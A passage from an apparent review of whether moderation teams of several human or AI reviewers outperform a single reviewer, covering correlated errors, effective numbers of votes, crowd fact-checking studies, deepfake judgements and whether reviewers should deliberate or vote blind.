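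Kaniovski's formula is exact for three votes in the hard-post example only because accuracy on the easy and hard halves is equally far from the average. With five reviewers, the formula gives 0.679, but the true figure is 0.703. In general, the correlation between pairs of reviewers does not determine how often a majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a model in which difficulty varies smoothly from item to item. With the same average accuracy and the same correlation of 0.298, a majority of three has an accuracy of 0.732 in that model, and it never does worse than one reviewer. Kaniovski also describes a family of cases in which correlation does not change the majority's accuracy.

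Kaniovski also finds that adding correlated voters can make a group's decisions worse up to a certain size and better after that. A platform with many hard posts should not count on the later improvement, because it comes partly from assuming that correlation fades as the group grows. The formula can describe a group of *n* voters only if the correlation is at most 2/(*n* − 1), but in the hard-post example the correlation stays at 0.298 however many people vote.

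Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, add learning to the same model. Jurors become more skilled with practice but also more alike as a consensus forms. In the long run, with their baseline settings, a jury of three or five does worse than one juror who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can do better. Platforms that keep the same few reviewers together may have the same problem, although the result depends on assumed learning curves and no one has fitted the model to moderators.

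### How many votes a team really has

A common summary of correlation is the effective number of independent votes. If *n* reviewers have accuracy *p* and correlation *c*, the share of them who are right on a post varies with a variance of

[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] × (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*),

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. Independent votes would give *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

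effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

With a correlation *c* of 0.298, three reviewers count as 1.9 independent votes, five as 2.3 and seven as 2.5. No number of reviewers can count as more than 1/*c*, or about 3.4.

The effective number of votes is useful for spotting waste, but it does not predict accuracy. In the hard-post example, it rises from 1.9 to 2.5 as the team grows from three to seven, while the majority's accuracy falls. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of what most reviewers think, and on the hard posts most reviewers are wrong.

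It also leaves out how often all the reviewers are wrong about the same post, and no way of counting votes can correct those decisions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 17 AI models were all wrong on 5.2% of 500 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could get more than 94.8% right. The actual rate of joint failure was about two and a half times the estimate based on pairwise correlations. A platform should therefore use its reference posts to count how often a whole team is wrong.

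### When three flags are weaker evidence than two

Shared errors also affect how many flags to require. Requiring more normally protects innocent authors, because independent reviewers seldom all make the same mistake. Li and Hai prove that this protection weakens as errors on innocent cases become more correlated. They also show that if errors on innocent cases are more correlated than judgements on guilty cases, unanimous flags can even be a sign that the reviewers are wrong.

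Suppose reviewers still flag 70% of violating posts, independently, and 10% of innocent posts. But now a tenth of the innocent posts look very much like violations, perhaps because they quote a slur in order to condemn it. Each reviewer flags 82% of those and 2% of the other innocent posts, which still averages 10%. In a queue where 5% of posts are violations, three reviewers produce these results:

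| Flags out of three | Chance of a violation, independent errors | Chance of a violation, with lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 25% |

When lookalikes are present, a post that all three reviewers flag is probably a quotation, and a post they disagree on is more likely to be a violation. Raising the threshold from two flags to three lowers precision from 0.31 to 0.25 and still cuts recall by more than half. The reviewers' error rates are the same in both columns, so a platform that measured only those rates would miss the difference.

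This example is extreme, but milder versions seem common, at least among AI models. In Li and Hai's tests on 28 models, accounting for correlation changed the best threshold in 41% of cases.

### How often people err together

No published study seems to measure how strongly professional moderators' errors are correlated. Agreement rates do not measure this, because two reviewers also agree when both are right. The abortion cases do not show how often reviewers make the same mistake, because the Oversight Board picked them for review.

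The best available figures come from labelling tasks other than content moderation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used three collections in which 100 people each answered the same questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated that ten people supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. A team of three with that correlation would have 2.3 to 2.6 effective votes.

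Results from the bird photographs that Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis used also suggest that mistakes are correlated. A majority of three votes was right 68.3% of the time, and a majority of seven was right 72.3% of the time. If all the photographs had been equally hard, those figures would have been 70.0% and 77.8%. By Kaniovski's formula, the result for three votes implies a correlation of about 0.09.

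Both estimates are probably too low for moderation. Kohli treats the majority answer of the 100 people as correct, so a misunderstanding shared by most of them is not counted as an error. Both estimates also use votes drawn at random from a crowd, which removes any influence of one voter on another. Few bird photographs or test sentences are meant to deceive anyone, whereas some posts are deliberate attempts to get past reviewers.

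### Panels of AI models

Platforms can now collect votes from several AI models for less than the price of one human review, but models from different companies may not make their mistakes independently. *ExpGuard* (2026) used three models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, to build a collection of safety labels. Each model assigned a text to one of 13 harm categories or called it harmless, and the text stayed in the collection only if at least two chose the same category. This rule is stricter than requiring two models to agree that a text is harmful in some way, but it still keeps any text that two models misread in the same way.

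Such shared misreadings are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the useful measure for them is how often models get the same questions wrong.

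Li and Hai measured how strongly models' errors were correlated on four yes-or-no tasks. Repeated runs of the same model made almost identical errors, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs was barely more accurate than one run. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. These correlations are between hidden scores assumed to lie behind the votes, and they are higher than correlations between the votes themselves. If two models are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 between their scores means a correlation of about 0.37 between their votes. Both would then be wrong on about 10% of items, compared with 4% if they erred independently. Li and Hai's statistical model implies that even a majority vote among an unlimited number of such models would be wrong about 14% of the time.

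Kohli reached a similar figure with a different method. The errors of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on the first collection, so their votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, which is useful, but nine independent votes would have been right almost every time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

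The next table compares majority votes of several models with the best single model on the same test. The last four rows come from *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*. Their scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
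|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law questions | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first collection) | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| The same question (second collection) | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| News topics | 11 | 87.4 | 91.3 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11 | 95.2 | 96.1 |
| Types of encyclopaedia entry | 11 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
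| Purpose of scientific citations | 11 | 79.1 | 81.9 |

The majority vote beat the best model once, by a margin within the noise. But finding the best model requires a labeled test set. Without one, the majority vote is a reasonable choice, since it ranked third or fourth among twelve entries on each of the last four tasks. A platform that has reference labels would usually do better to pick one good model.

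More elaborate ways of combining the votes do not solve the problem. On Kohli's first collection, the Dawid–Skene model, which treats agreement as a sign of skill, scored 70.7%, below the plain majority. Weighting models by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Newer methods make the same independence assumption. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, weights AI judges by estimated reliability. The method does well on three collections of quality ratings, but it still assumes the ratings are independent once the item's quality is fixed.

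### Models that vote on harmful posts

Results on posts themselves are similar. Wang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well models agreed with the majority label of three crowd workers. On hate speech, the six models averaged 0.38 and the best scored 0.46, while majorities of three models averaged 0.43. On conspiracy claims, the corresponding scores were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.62. Majorities of five models did slightly worse than majorities of three. The crowd workers agreed poorly with each other, so these scores partly reflect noise in the reference labels.

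The most encouraging result comes from a competition to detect harmful German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, trained hundreds of models and picked nine for each of four tasks, favouring models that did badly on different parts of the data. The nine differed in the underlying language model, the training method or the labels they had trained on, and their majority vote gave the final label. The system came first on all four tasks. In tests on the training data, leaving out one of the three groups of models lowered macro-F1 by 2 to 8 points, though part of that drop came from having fewer votes.

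Steigerwald and colleagues attribute their result to independent errors, but their evidence is indirect. The organisers withheld the right answers, so the team could measure only how often its models disagreed on the final test, and models can disagree because some are worse. The team also gives no final score for the best single model. The result does suggest that deliberately training models to differ works better than collecting models from different companies. On Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different companies (0.44 against 0.39), and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

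### Making errors less alike

Clearer rules are the most promising remedy because they address the hard posts directly. If a better definition raised accuracy on the hard half of the earlier example from 45% to 60%, a single reviewer's accuracy would rise from 70% to 77.5%, and three votes would reach 82%. Before the change, the two extra votes barely improved accuracy.

Tests on models suggest that good rules can improve a team's decisions and also reduce the need for a team. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models different amounts of the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and compared their decisions with human labels. Detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. When two models still disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy, such as the definition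 of rudeness and an exception to it, which can show a policy team what to rewrite. In the AI-CROWD tests, fuller definitions of the citation labels raised the majority vote's score from 75.7 to 79.1 and the best single model's score from 76.7 to 81.9.

Mixed teams help only if somebody on them knows what the others miss. If two reviewers are each right on 45% of the hard posts, and a third who recognises the coded language is right on 90%, their majority is right on 65%. With three reviewers who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right on only 43%. Sending the hard posts to the third reviewer alone would be better still, if the platform could identify them. Politically mixed teams may work differently, since their members' biases can cancel out.

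Blind voting takes little effort and keeps reviewers from repeating each other's mistakes by copying votes. It should also cover appeals, because a second reviewer who can see that a colleague removed the post has seen that colleague's vote. Vague rules or missing context can still lead reviewers to the same mistake, and blind voting also gives up whatever reviewers might learn by discussing the case.

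Combining people with models is attractive because they may find different posts difficult. Suppose each person and each model is right 80% of the time. The correlation between two models' errors is 0.37, the correlation between two people's errors is 0.1, and people's errors are independent of models' errors. If only pairwise correlations matter, as in Kaniovski's formula, the majorities compare as follows.

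| Team | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| Three models | 78.9% |
| Two models and one person | 86.0% |
| One model and two people | 88.6% |

The assumption that people and models err independently is optimistic, since a post that lacks context is hard for both. It fails if reviewers see the model's answer before voting. Models also need to differ from each other, because two runs of the same model will nearly always agree and so outvote a single person who disagrees.

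A platform can instead let a model decide alone unless it seems likely to be wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026) trained a second model to predict a moderation model's mistakes from signals such as the probabilities that model assigned to its answers, and sent the risky cases to people. On moderation tasks covering several languages and media, this balanced accuracy and cost better than existing measures of uncertainty did. The benefit depends on people being right where the model is wrong, so a platform should check its human reviewers' accuracy on the escalated posts.

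## Do small teams beat a single reviewer on real posts?

Shared errors reduce the benefit of extra reviewers, and only experiments can show how much benefit remains on real posts. Most experiments have compared a crowd of untrained people with a professional. A platform deciding whether to pay for a second and third reviewer needs to compare a team with a single member of that team. Some studies publish enough figures to make both comparisons.

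### Political posts from a Russian campaign

Thebault-Spieker and colleagues tested teams of three on tweets from accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation behind a disinformation campaign around the 2016 US election. They drew 1,500 tweets each from accounts aimed at liberals, accounts aimed at conservatives and accounts that shared news. Two experts on the research team decided which tweets were political. Their agreement rose from 76% in a practice round to 91%. They then split the remaining four fifths of the tweets between them, so most of the reference labels are one person's judgement. They labelled 38% of the tweets as political.

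The reviewers were 468 American workers on Mechanical Turk, who judged 1,149 tweets in randomly formed teams of three. Each worker judged ten tweets, including two repeats to test consistency. The researchers told the workers they were moderating a real website that was banning political content. Some workers answered the question "Is this political?", and others applied Twitter's policy on political content.

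| | Plain question: precision | Plain question: recall | Twitter's policy: precision | Twitter's policy: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Majority vote | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| One-yes rule | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

At face value, majority vote kept precision about the same as one worker's and cut recall by more than a third. The one-yes rule raised precision by 0.12 to 0.15, and the researchers used it for the rest of their analysis. Teams that mixed Democrats, Republicans and people with other affiliations had 2.2 times the odds of a correct decision under the one-yes rule. For a tweet from a news-sharing account, judged by the plain question, those higher odds would raise the chance of a correct decision from about 83% to 92%.

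### Why the team figures cannot be right

A lower threshold never reduces recall on the same votes. A one-yes team catches every political tweet that any of its members catches, so its recall must at least match its average member's. For the plain question that average is 0.69, so the published recall of 0.41 is impossible. The published precision is also impossible, because if both rules catch 41% of the political tweets, the one-yes rule must wrongly flag at least as many other tweets as majority vote does, and its precision cannot be higher.

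Majority vote's recall of 0.41 is also too low for workers who each catch 69% of political tweets. In a team of three such workers, a political tweet gets 2.07 flags on average. A tweet gets at most three flags if the majority catches it and at most one if the majority misses it, so if the majority catches a share *x*, the average is at most 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*. For the average to reach 2.07, *x* must be at least 0.53, however the workers' errors are related. A recall of 0.41 is possible only if the workers in complete teams did far worse than the workers as a whole.

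The researchers say they added teams of two to the one-yes analysis because exclusions had left some teams short. The two rules therefore covered partly different tweets, which could make the comparison between them less reliable. This difference cannot explain why one-yes teams caught less than a single worker, since a team of two also catches whatever either member catches.

The published precision and recall look more like those of a unanimity rule. If workers erred independently, requiring teams of two or three to be unanimous would give a recall between 0.33 and 0.48 on the plain question and a precision between 0.92 and 0.98. Shared errors would lower the precision towards the published 0.88.

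But the published accuracies don't fit a unanimity rule or the published recall. With 38% of tweets political, a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.41 imply an accuracy of about 75%. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues report one-yes accuracies of 81% to 92% for the plain question, depending on the type of account, and 92% to 94% for Twitter's policy. Those numbers fit a different scoring method, which counts a team as correct if at least one member was right. On that measure, two independent workers would reach 90% to 97% with the plain question, and shared errors would lower those figures. A platform couldn't use this method as a decision rule, because it would already need to know the right answer to choose which member to follow.

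If that is how the researchers scored the teams, the advantage of mixed teams may come from team size. A team of three is more likely than a team of two to include people of different affiliations and to include someone who is right. The statistical model behind the 2.2 figure adjusts for the interface and the type of account but not for team size.

The participant counts also don't add up. The researchers hired 627 workers and excluded 190 who withheld consent, 43 who answered the repeated tweets inconsistently and 113 whose stated ideology and party did not match. That leaves 281 people, not the reported 468. The total may be right and the exclusions wrong. Each person judged eight different tweets, so 468 people would supply 3.3 votes per tweet, about what teams of three need, while 281 would supply only two. The preprint of Thebault-Spieker and colleagues has the same figures as the published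 version.

Unless somebody reanalyses the votes, the experiment provides no evidence for or against majority vote, the one-yes rule or mixed teams. The figures for single workers are consistent with each other, though. Their precision and recall on the plain question imply an accuracy of 79%, close to the 77% average of the published accuracies. Workers did worst on tweets from accounts aimed at liberals (69% to 73% correct, compared with 83% or 84% for accounts aimed at conservatives). Only about one in eight tweets from the accounts aimed at liberals was political by the experts' definition, so most of the mistakes there must have been non-political tweets marked as political.

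### Crowds and fact-checkers

Better evidence comes from research on misinformation, where platforms hoped ordinary people could extend the work of a few professional fact-checkers. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk each rated 20 of the articles from the headline and opening lines, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half of them also saw the publisher's name.

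The researchers averaged the ratings of crowds of different sizes, each with equal numbers from each side of politics, and calculated the correlation between these averages and the fact-checkers' average. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. For lay raters who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.58 with eight raters, which did not differ significantly from 0.62, and 0.66 with 22. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

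However, Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average of three is easier to match because it varies less than one person's ratings. If two fact-checkers' ratings have a correlation of 0.62, the average of three has (1 + 2 × 0.62)/3, or 0.75, of the variance of one person's ratings. Dividing 0.62 by the square root of that, 0.86, gives a correlation of about 0.72 between one fact-checker and the average of three others. By that standard, 22 lay raters at 0.66 fell short of one professional. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) re-examined the study's appendix in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* and found that even about fifty lay raters did slightly worse than one fact-checker on a like-for-like comparison.

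Later papers tend to repeat the simpler version. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, for example, cites recent experiments as evidence that fairly small groups of non-experts can be as accurate as experts.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a much less favourable result. They collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication and took the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the right answer. They give the main figures in their own account, *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021). Crowds that decided by their most common answer were right less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people with high political knowledge were right 64% of the time. One fact-checker agreed with the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Machine-learning methods that took the crowd's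 answers as input reached 68% at best, against 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles. Two methods reached 68%, one using 25 ordinary people and the other using ten knowledgeable ones.

### Why the results differed

Godel and colleagues suggested three reasons. They chose only popular stories from low-quality sources, while the articles from Facebook also included mainstream news. They asked for ratings while the stories were new, often before other people had checked them. And their raters read the full article, while the other team's raters saw only the headline and opening lines.

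Resnick and colleagues could test some of this because they had new raters judge most of the articles from both studies. They used three procedures, each with a separate group of workers. The first group read the article and rated how misleading it was from 1 to 7. The second also searched for evidence and pasted in a link to the best they found. The third reviewed links that the second group had collected. Every article received 54 ratings under each procedure, a third each from liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists who did their own research supplied the reference ratings, and the researchers scored both crowds and journalists by their correlation with one journalist whose ratings they had set aside.

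Results were broadly similar for both collections, so the choice of articles explained little. On the stories from low-quality sources, lay raters agreed less with journalists, but journalists also agreed less with each other, and 19 lay raters did better than three journalists. Chance may explain part of the gap. With 135 articles, a measured accuracy of about 65% has a margin of error of 8 points either way, so a crowd of 25 that scored 62% and a fact-checker who scored 69% could be equally accurate.

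Timing remains a possible cause. Resnick and colleagues collected their ratings weeks or months after publication, when a search could turn up corrections, whereas a platform usually has to decide about a post while it is spreading.

The scoring differed too. A correlation measures how well a crowd's ratings put articles in the right order, while an accuracy score depends on the cutoff between true and false. Suppose a crowd's average rating is 3 out of 7 for true stories and 3.8 for false ones. The ratings separate the two groups, but a rule that called stories false only above the midpoint of 4 would miss nearly all the false ones. A platform can adjust the cutoff if it has reference labels.

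### What each extra rater added

The figures from Resnick and colleagues also allow a comparison between one lay rater and a small team of them. If one rater has a correlation *r*₁ with a journalist, and two lay raters' ratings have a correlation *c* with each other, the average of *k* raters has a correlation with the journalist of

*r*ₖ = *r*₁ × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)).

The fraction under the root is the effective number of votes from the discussion of correlated errors, except that *c* here is the correlation between the ratings themselves. The researchers give *r*₁ and *c* for each procedure, and for the panel sizes they report, the formula matches their correlations to within about 0.01. The next table applies it to small teams.

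| Raters averaged | Read the article | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

For comparison, one journalist's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with another's, the average of two journalists had 0.70, and the average of three had 0.73. So three or four lay raters who searched for evidence matched one journalist, at a cost of about $4 an article, and it took about 15 to match three journalists. When raters only read the article, even 54 of them did not match two journalists.

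Going from one rater to three added about 0.12 under every procedure. Going from three to seven added only about half as much, although it takes twice as many extra raters. Asking one person to search added 0.06, about as much as those four extra raters. Searching takes time, and the researchers paid $1 for each rating that involved research, compared with $0.50 for one that didn't. At those prices, three people who search cost as much as six who only read, and the three do slightly better.

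Raters who reviewed the same few links did as well individually as those who searched alone, but adding members to their groups helped less. Their ratings were more alike (*c* was 0.51, compared with 0.46), probably because the shared links led them to make the same mistakes. In groups of five, the independent searchers did better in more than 98% of the researchers' resampled sets of articles.

Some of the benefit of searching may come from the searchers being more diligent to begin with, since only 28% of the workers assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only read the article. La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) used a better crowd-work platform and an improved task in *Crowdsourced fact-checking*, and found much higher agreement with experts than earlier studies had. Both results suggest that a platform should improve its reviewers' working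 conditions before it buys more votes.

Adding raters also brings crowds into agreement with each other sooner than with experts. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), a crowd of students and a crowd of freelancers rated the credibility of news articles. The correlation between the two crowds rose from about 0.4 with one rater each to 0.9 with 15. Their correlation with scientists reached about 0.72 with 15 raters and was no higher with 25. A platform that judged its crowd by whether repeated panels gave the same answer would have seen steady improvement after the crowd had stopped getting closer to the scientists.

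### Does political balance help?

Political balance made little difference to accuracy in these studies. In Godel and colleagues' study, balanced and randomly chosen crowds both stayed below 63% accuracy. Allen and colleagues found that Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did, but that a crowd of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced crowd of 26. In crowds that large, the weaker raters' scattered mistakes cancel out. Selection mattered more for small crowds. Using only Democrats, only people with high political knowledge, or only people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

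In the study by Resnick and colleagues, liberal raters agreed with journalists much more than conservative raters did. Among people who searched for evidence, it took about two liberals or between five and six conservatives to match one journalist. Among people who only read the article, 18 conservatives were not enough. The liberals may have judged more accurately, or the journalists may lean the same way, and the researchers say that their data cannot separate bias from expertise. In either case, a platform that picked its reviewers by their agreement with journalists would end up with a mostly liberal team.

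Searching for evidence increased agreement between liberals and conservatives. On political articles from the Facebook collection, the correlation between the average liberal and average conservative rating was 0.69 among people who only read the article and 0.81 among those who searched. On non-political articles, it was at least 0.90 under every procedure.

*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote notes on posts together instead of voting on them. Politically diverse teams wrote better notes on Republican posts, but the mix made no meaningful difference for Democratic ones.

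The stronger reason to balance a panel politically is trust. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. Even if a balanced panel is no more accurate than a one-sided one, it might be easier to defend to the people whose posts it judges.

### When most reviewers miss the same fakes

Extra votes did harm in an experiment on deepfakes, which are videos whose sound or picture has been altered with AI. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) had ten crowd workers judge each of 96 videos. Half the videos came from AV-Deepfake1M, a collection of mostly very short clips, and half from the Trusted Media Challenge, whose clips run to about a minute. Each half had 12 authentic videos and 36 fakes. Both collections record which videos were altered, so the reference labels don't depend on anyone's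 opinion.

The researchers compared majority vote, which counted a five-to-five tie as authentic, with the Dempster–Shafer method. Dempster–Shafer treats each vote as evidence whose strength depends on the worker's record, and leaves the rest of the weight undecided. The accuracy for one worker in the table is calculated from the published error rates.

| | AV-Deepfake1M: fakes missed | Authentic videos flagged | Accuracy | Trusted Media Challenge: fakes missed | Authentic videos flagged | Accuracy |
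|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 55% | 22.5% | 53% | 37% | 22.5% | 67% |
| Majority of ten | 72% | 8% | 44% | 44% | 8% | 65% |
| Dempster–Shafer, ten votes | 64% | 25% | 46% | 33% | 17% | 71% |

On the short clips, ten workers deciding by majority were right less often than one worker alone. Each worker caught only 45% of the fakes, so a majority caught even fewer. On the longer clips, each worker caught 63%. Ten independent workers with that recall would have caught about 71% by majority, but the real teams caught 56%. As in the earlier example of easy and hard posts, the workers must have mostly missed the same videos. Workers in both collections struggled with fakes that altered both sound and pictures, judging them authentic about 60% of the time. The researchers also did not tell workers beforehand to keep their sound on, which may have led several people to miss the same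 audio fakes.

The Dempster–Shafer method was slightly more accurate than majority vote in both collections, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each worker judged only four videos, so the method had to estimate a worker's reliability from three other answers.

A lower threshold would have caught more fakes. The one-yes rule would have caught 35 of the 36 fakes among the short clips and all 36 among the longer ones, but it would also have flagged about 92% of the authentic videos if workers' false flags were independent. Since a worker flagged 22.5% of authentic videos and 45% of the fakes among the short clips, the condition for a good quorum suggests a threshold of about three or four flags out of ten.

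Whether the team or the single worker looks better also depends on how many videos are fake. Three quarters of these videos were fake, so a rule that missed fakes lost a lot of accuracy. If only 5% of the videos in a queue were fake and the error rates on the short clips stayed the same, one worker would be right 76% of the time and a majority of ten 89% of the time, because the majority wrongly flags far fewer authentic videos. But the majority would catch 28% of the fakes, compared with 45% for one worker. These figures are rough because the majority's 8% false-flag rate is based on one video out of 12 in each collection.

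### Which conditions go with gains

| What reviewers judged | Reviewers | Reference label | Effect of adding reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an older article is misleading | Screened crowd workers who searched for evidence | One journalist | Correlation rises from 0.52 with one to 0.65 with three |
| Whether a headline is accurate | Crowd workers, no research | Average of three fact-checkers | Correlation reaches 0.58 with eight and 0.66 with 22 |
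| Whether a new story is false | Survey respondents | Most common verdict of fact-checkers | Simple crowd rules reach 64% correct at best, against 72.8% for one fact-checker |
| Whether a short video is fake | Crowd workers | Known from how the video was made | Accuracy falls from 53% with one to 44% with ten |

Extra votes seem to help when reviewers are skilled at the cases that matter and hurt when they are not. They helped people who had looked for evidence and judged older stories, where there was evidence to find. They lowered recall where most workers could not see what was wrong with a video. Whether the reviewers are professionals matters less. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, even journalists did better in pairs, with a correlation of 0.70 for two and 0.65 for one, although lay raters gained more because their individual ratings were noisier.

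The clearest gains came from averaging ratings on a scale, which preserves the difference between a reviewer who finds an article slightly misleading and one who finds it completely false. Yes-or-no votes lose that difference, and taking a majority also fixes the threshold at one half. Platforms could instead collect ratings and set the threshold afterwards. Allen and colleagues recommend using the crowd's average rating as one input to the ranking of posts, so that a doubtful article reaches fewer people without anyone having to rule on whether it is false.

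Teams also do better where experts agree, partly because the reference label is more reliable there. The three fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49% of articles. A crowd of 26 was right about 83% of the time on articles where all three agreed and 74% of the time on the others. When the experts are divided, we can't tell how much of the crowd's disagreement with them is the crowd's mistake.

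Experts agree more about whether a statement is false than about how false it is. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the verdicts of the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact on statements by Donald Trump. The two organisations agreed moderately on how deceptive the statements were and almost completely on whether they were true. However, the study covered only statements that both had chosen to check, which may have been clearer than most.

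None of the crowd experiments resembles ordinary enforcement, in which trained reviewers apply a written policy to a queue where violations are rare. Pinterest's comparison on adult content, described earlier, is closer because it used the platform's own reviewers and rules. Three non-experts did only slightly better than one there, a much smaller gain than the jury theorem predicts for independent reviewers of ordinary skill.

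## Should team members vote alone or discuss the case?

Reviewers who vote alone cannot tell each other what they noticed. On one of the abortion posts, two reviewers outvoted a third who rightly found no violation, perhaps without learning what the third had seen. If they had discussed the post, the third reviewer could have explained that its author was mocking opponents, and the other two might have changed their minds. But they might instead have persuaded the third to change a correct vote.

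In the *New York University Law Review*, the legal scholar Sunstein lists three ways for a group to pool what its members know: averaging their separate judgements, deliberating, or betting on the answer in a market. A market needs a later event to settle the bets, which a disputed post rarely has, so platforms mostly choose between averaging and deliberating.

People who favour separate votes want to keep them independent. If the first person to speak sways the rest, three votes carry little more information than one. Elster's *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries* gives classical Athens and present-day Brazil as examples of courts that forbid jurors to deliberate and make them vote in secret, and also mentions jurors' tendency to conform. People who favour discussion reply that independent votes are worth little if everyone misses the same thing. One member who knows a slang term can correct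 two who don't, and the discussion gives the team a reason it can share with the user. Legal scholars have not settled the question for courts either. *Waiving Jury Deliberation* describes pervasive uncertainty about how reliable deliberation is, and argues that defendants should therefore be free to refuse it.

### When talking improves the decision

A small model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose three reviewers vote independently, each is right with probability *p*, and they then discuss the post. If they already agree, assume that talking changes nothing. If they are split, let *a* be the chance that a lone reviewer who is right persuades the other two, and *b* the chance that a lone reviewer who is wrong does so. The team's accuracy after the discussion is

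*P*₃ − 3*p*²(1 − *p*)*b* + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²*a*,

where *P*₃ is the accuracy of a plain majority vote. The second term counts the correct majorities that a mistaken colleague overturns, and the third counts the mistaken majorities that a correct colleague rescues. Discussion helps when *a*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

The table gives that break-even ratio for different levels of skill. The last column assumes that a lone dissenter persuades the others half the time when right and a fifth of the time when wrong. These rates are invented for illustration.

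| Accuracy of each reviewer | Break-even ratio *a*/*b* | Majority, separate votes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 42.5% | 56.3% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 64.8% | 70.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 97.2% | 93.7% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 99.3% | 96.9% |

Discussion helps on posts that most reviewers misjudge, even if lone dissenters argue no better than anyone else, because most of those dissenters are right. On easy posts, most lone dissenters are wrong, so listening to them does more harm than good unless the group is very good at telling sound arguments from poor ones.

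In the earlier queue, reviewers were right on 95% of the easy posts and 45% of the hard ones. Discussing every post would raise the accuracy of a team of three from 70.9% to 76.6%, and discussing only the hard ones would raise it to 77.8%. The platform doesn't know which posts are hard, but split votes are a good clue, since they occur on 14% of the easy posts and 74% of the hard ones. If reviewers vote first and discuss only the splits, they reach the same decisions as if they had discussed everything, while discussing 44% of posts.

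Discussion might not help, for two reasons. On 17% of the hard posts, all three reviewers are wrong, so none of them can correct the others. Members may also give way to the majority, in which case *a* and *b* are both zero and the discussion takes time without changing any decision.

### Experiments with online juries

Fan and Zhang (2020), in *Digital Juries*, tried both procedures on moderation cases, with 82 participants in juries of six. Some jurors voted blind in a single round, each giving a toxicity score and a recommended action. Others talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting, with no upper time limit, and could change their votes. For comparison, participants also saw cases in which the platform announced its decision and its reasons.

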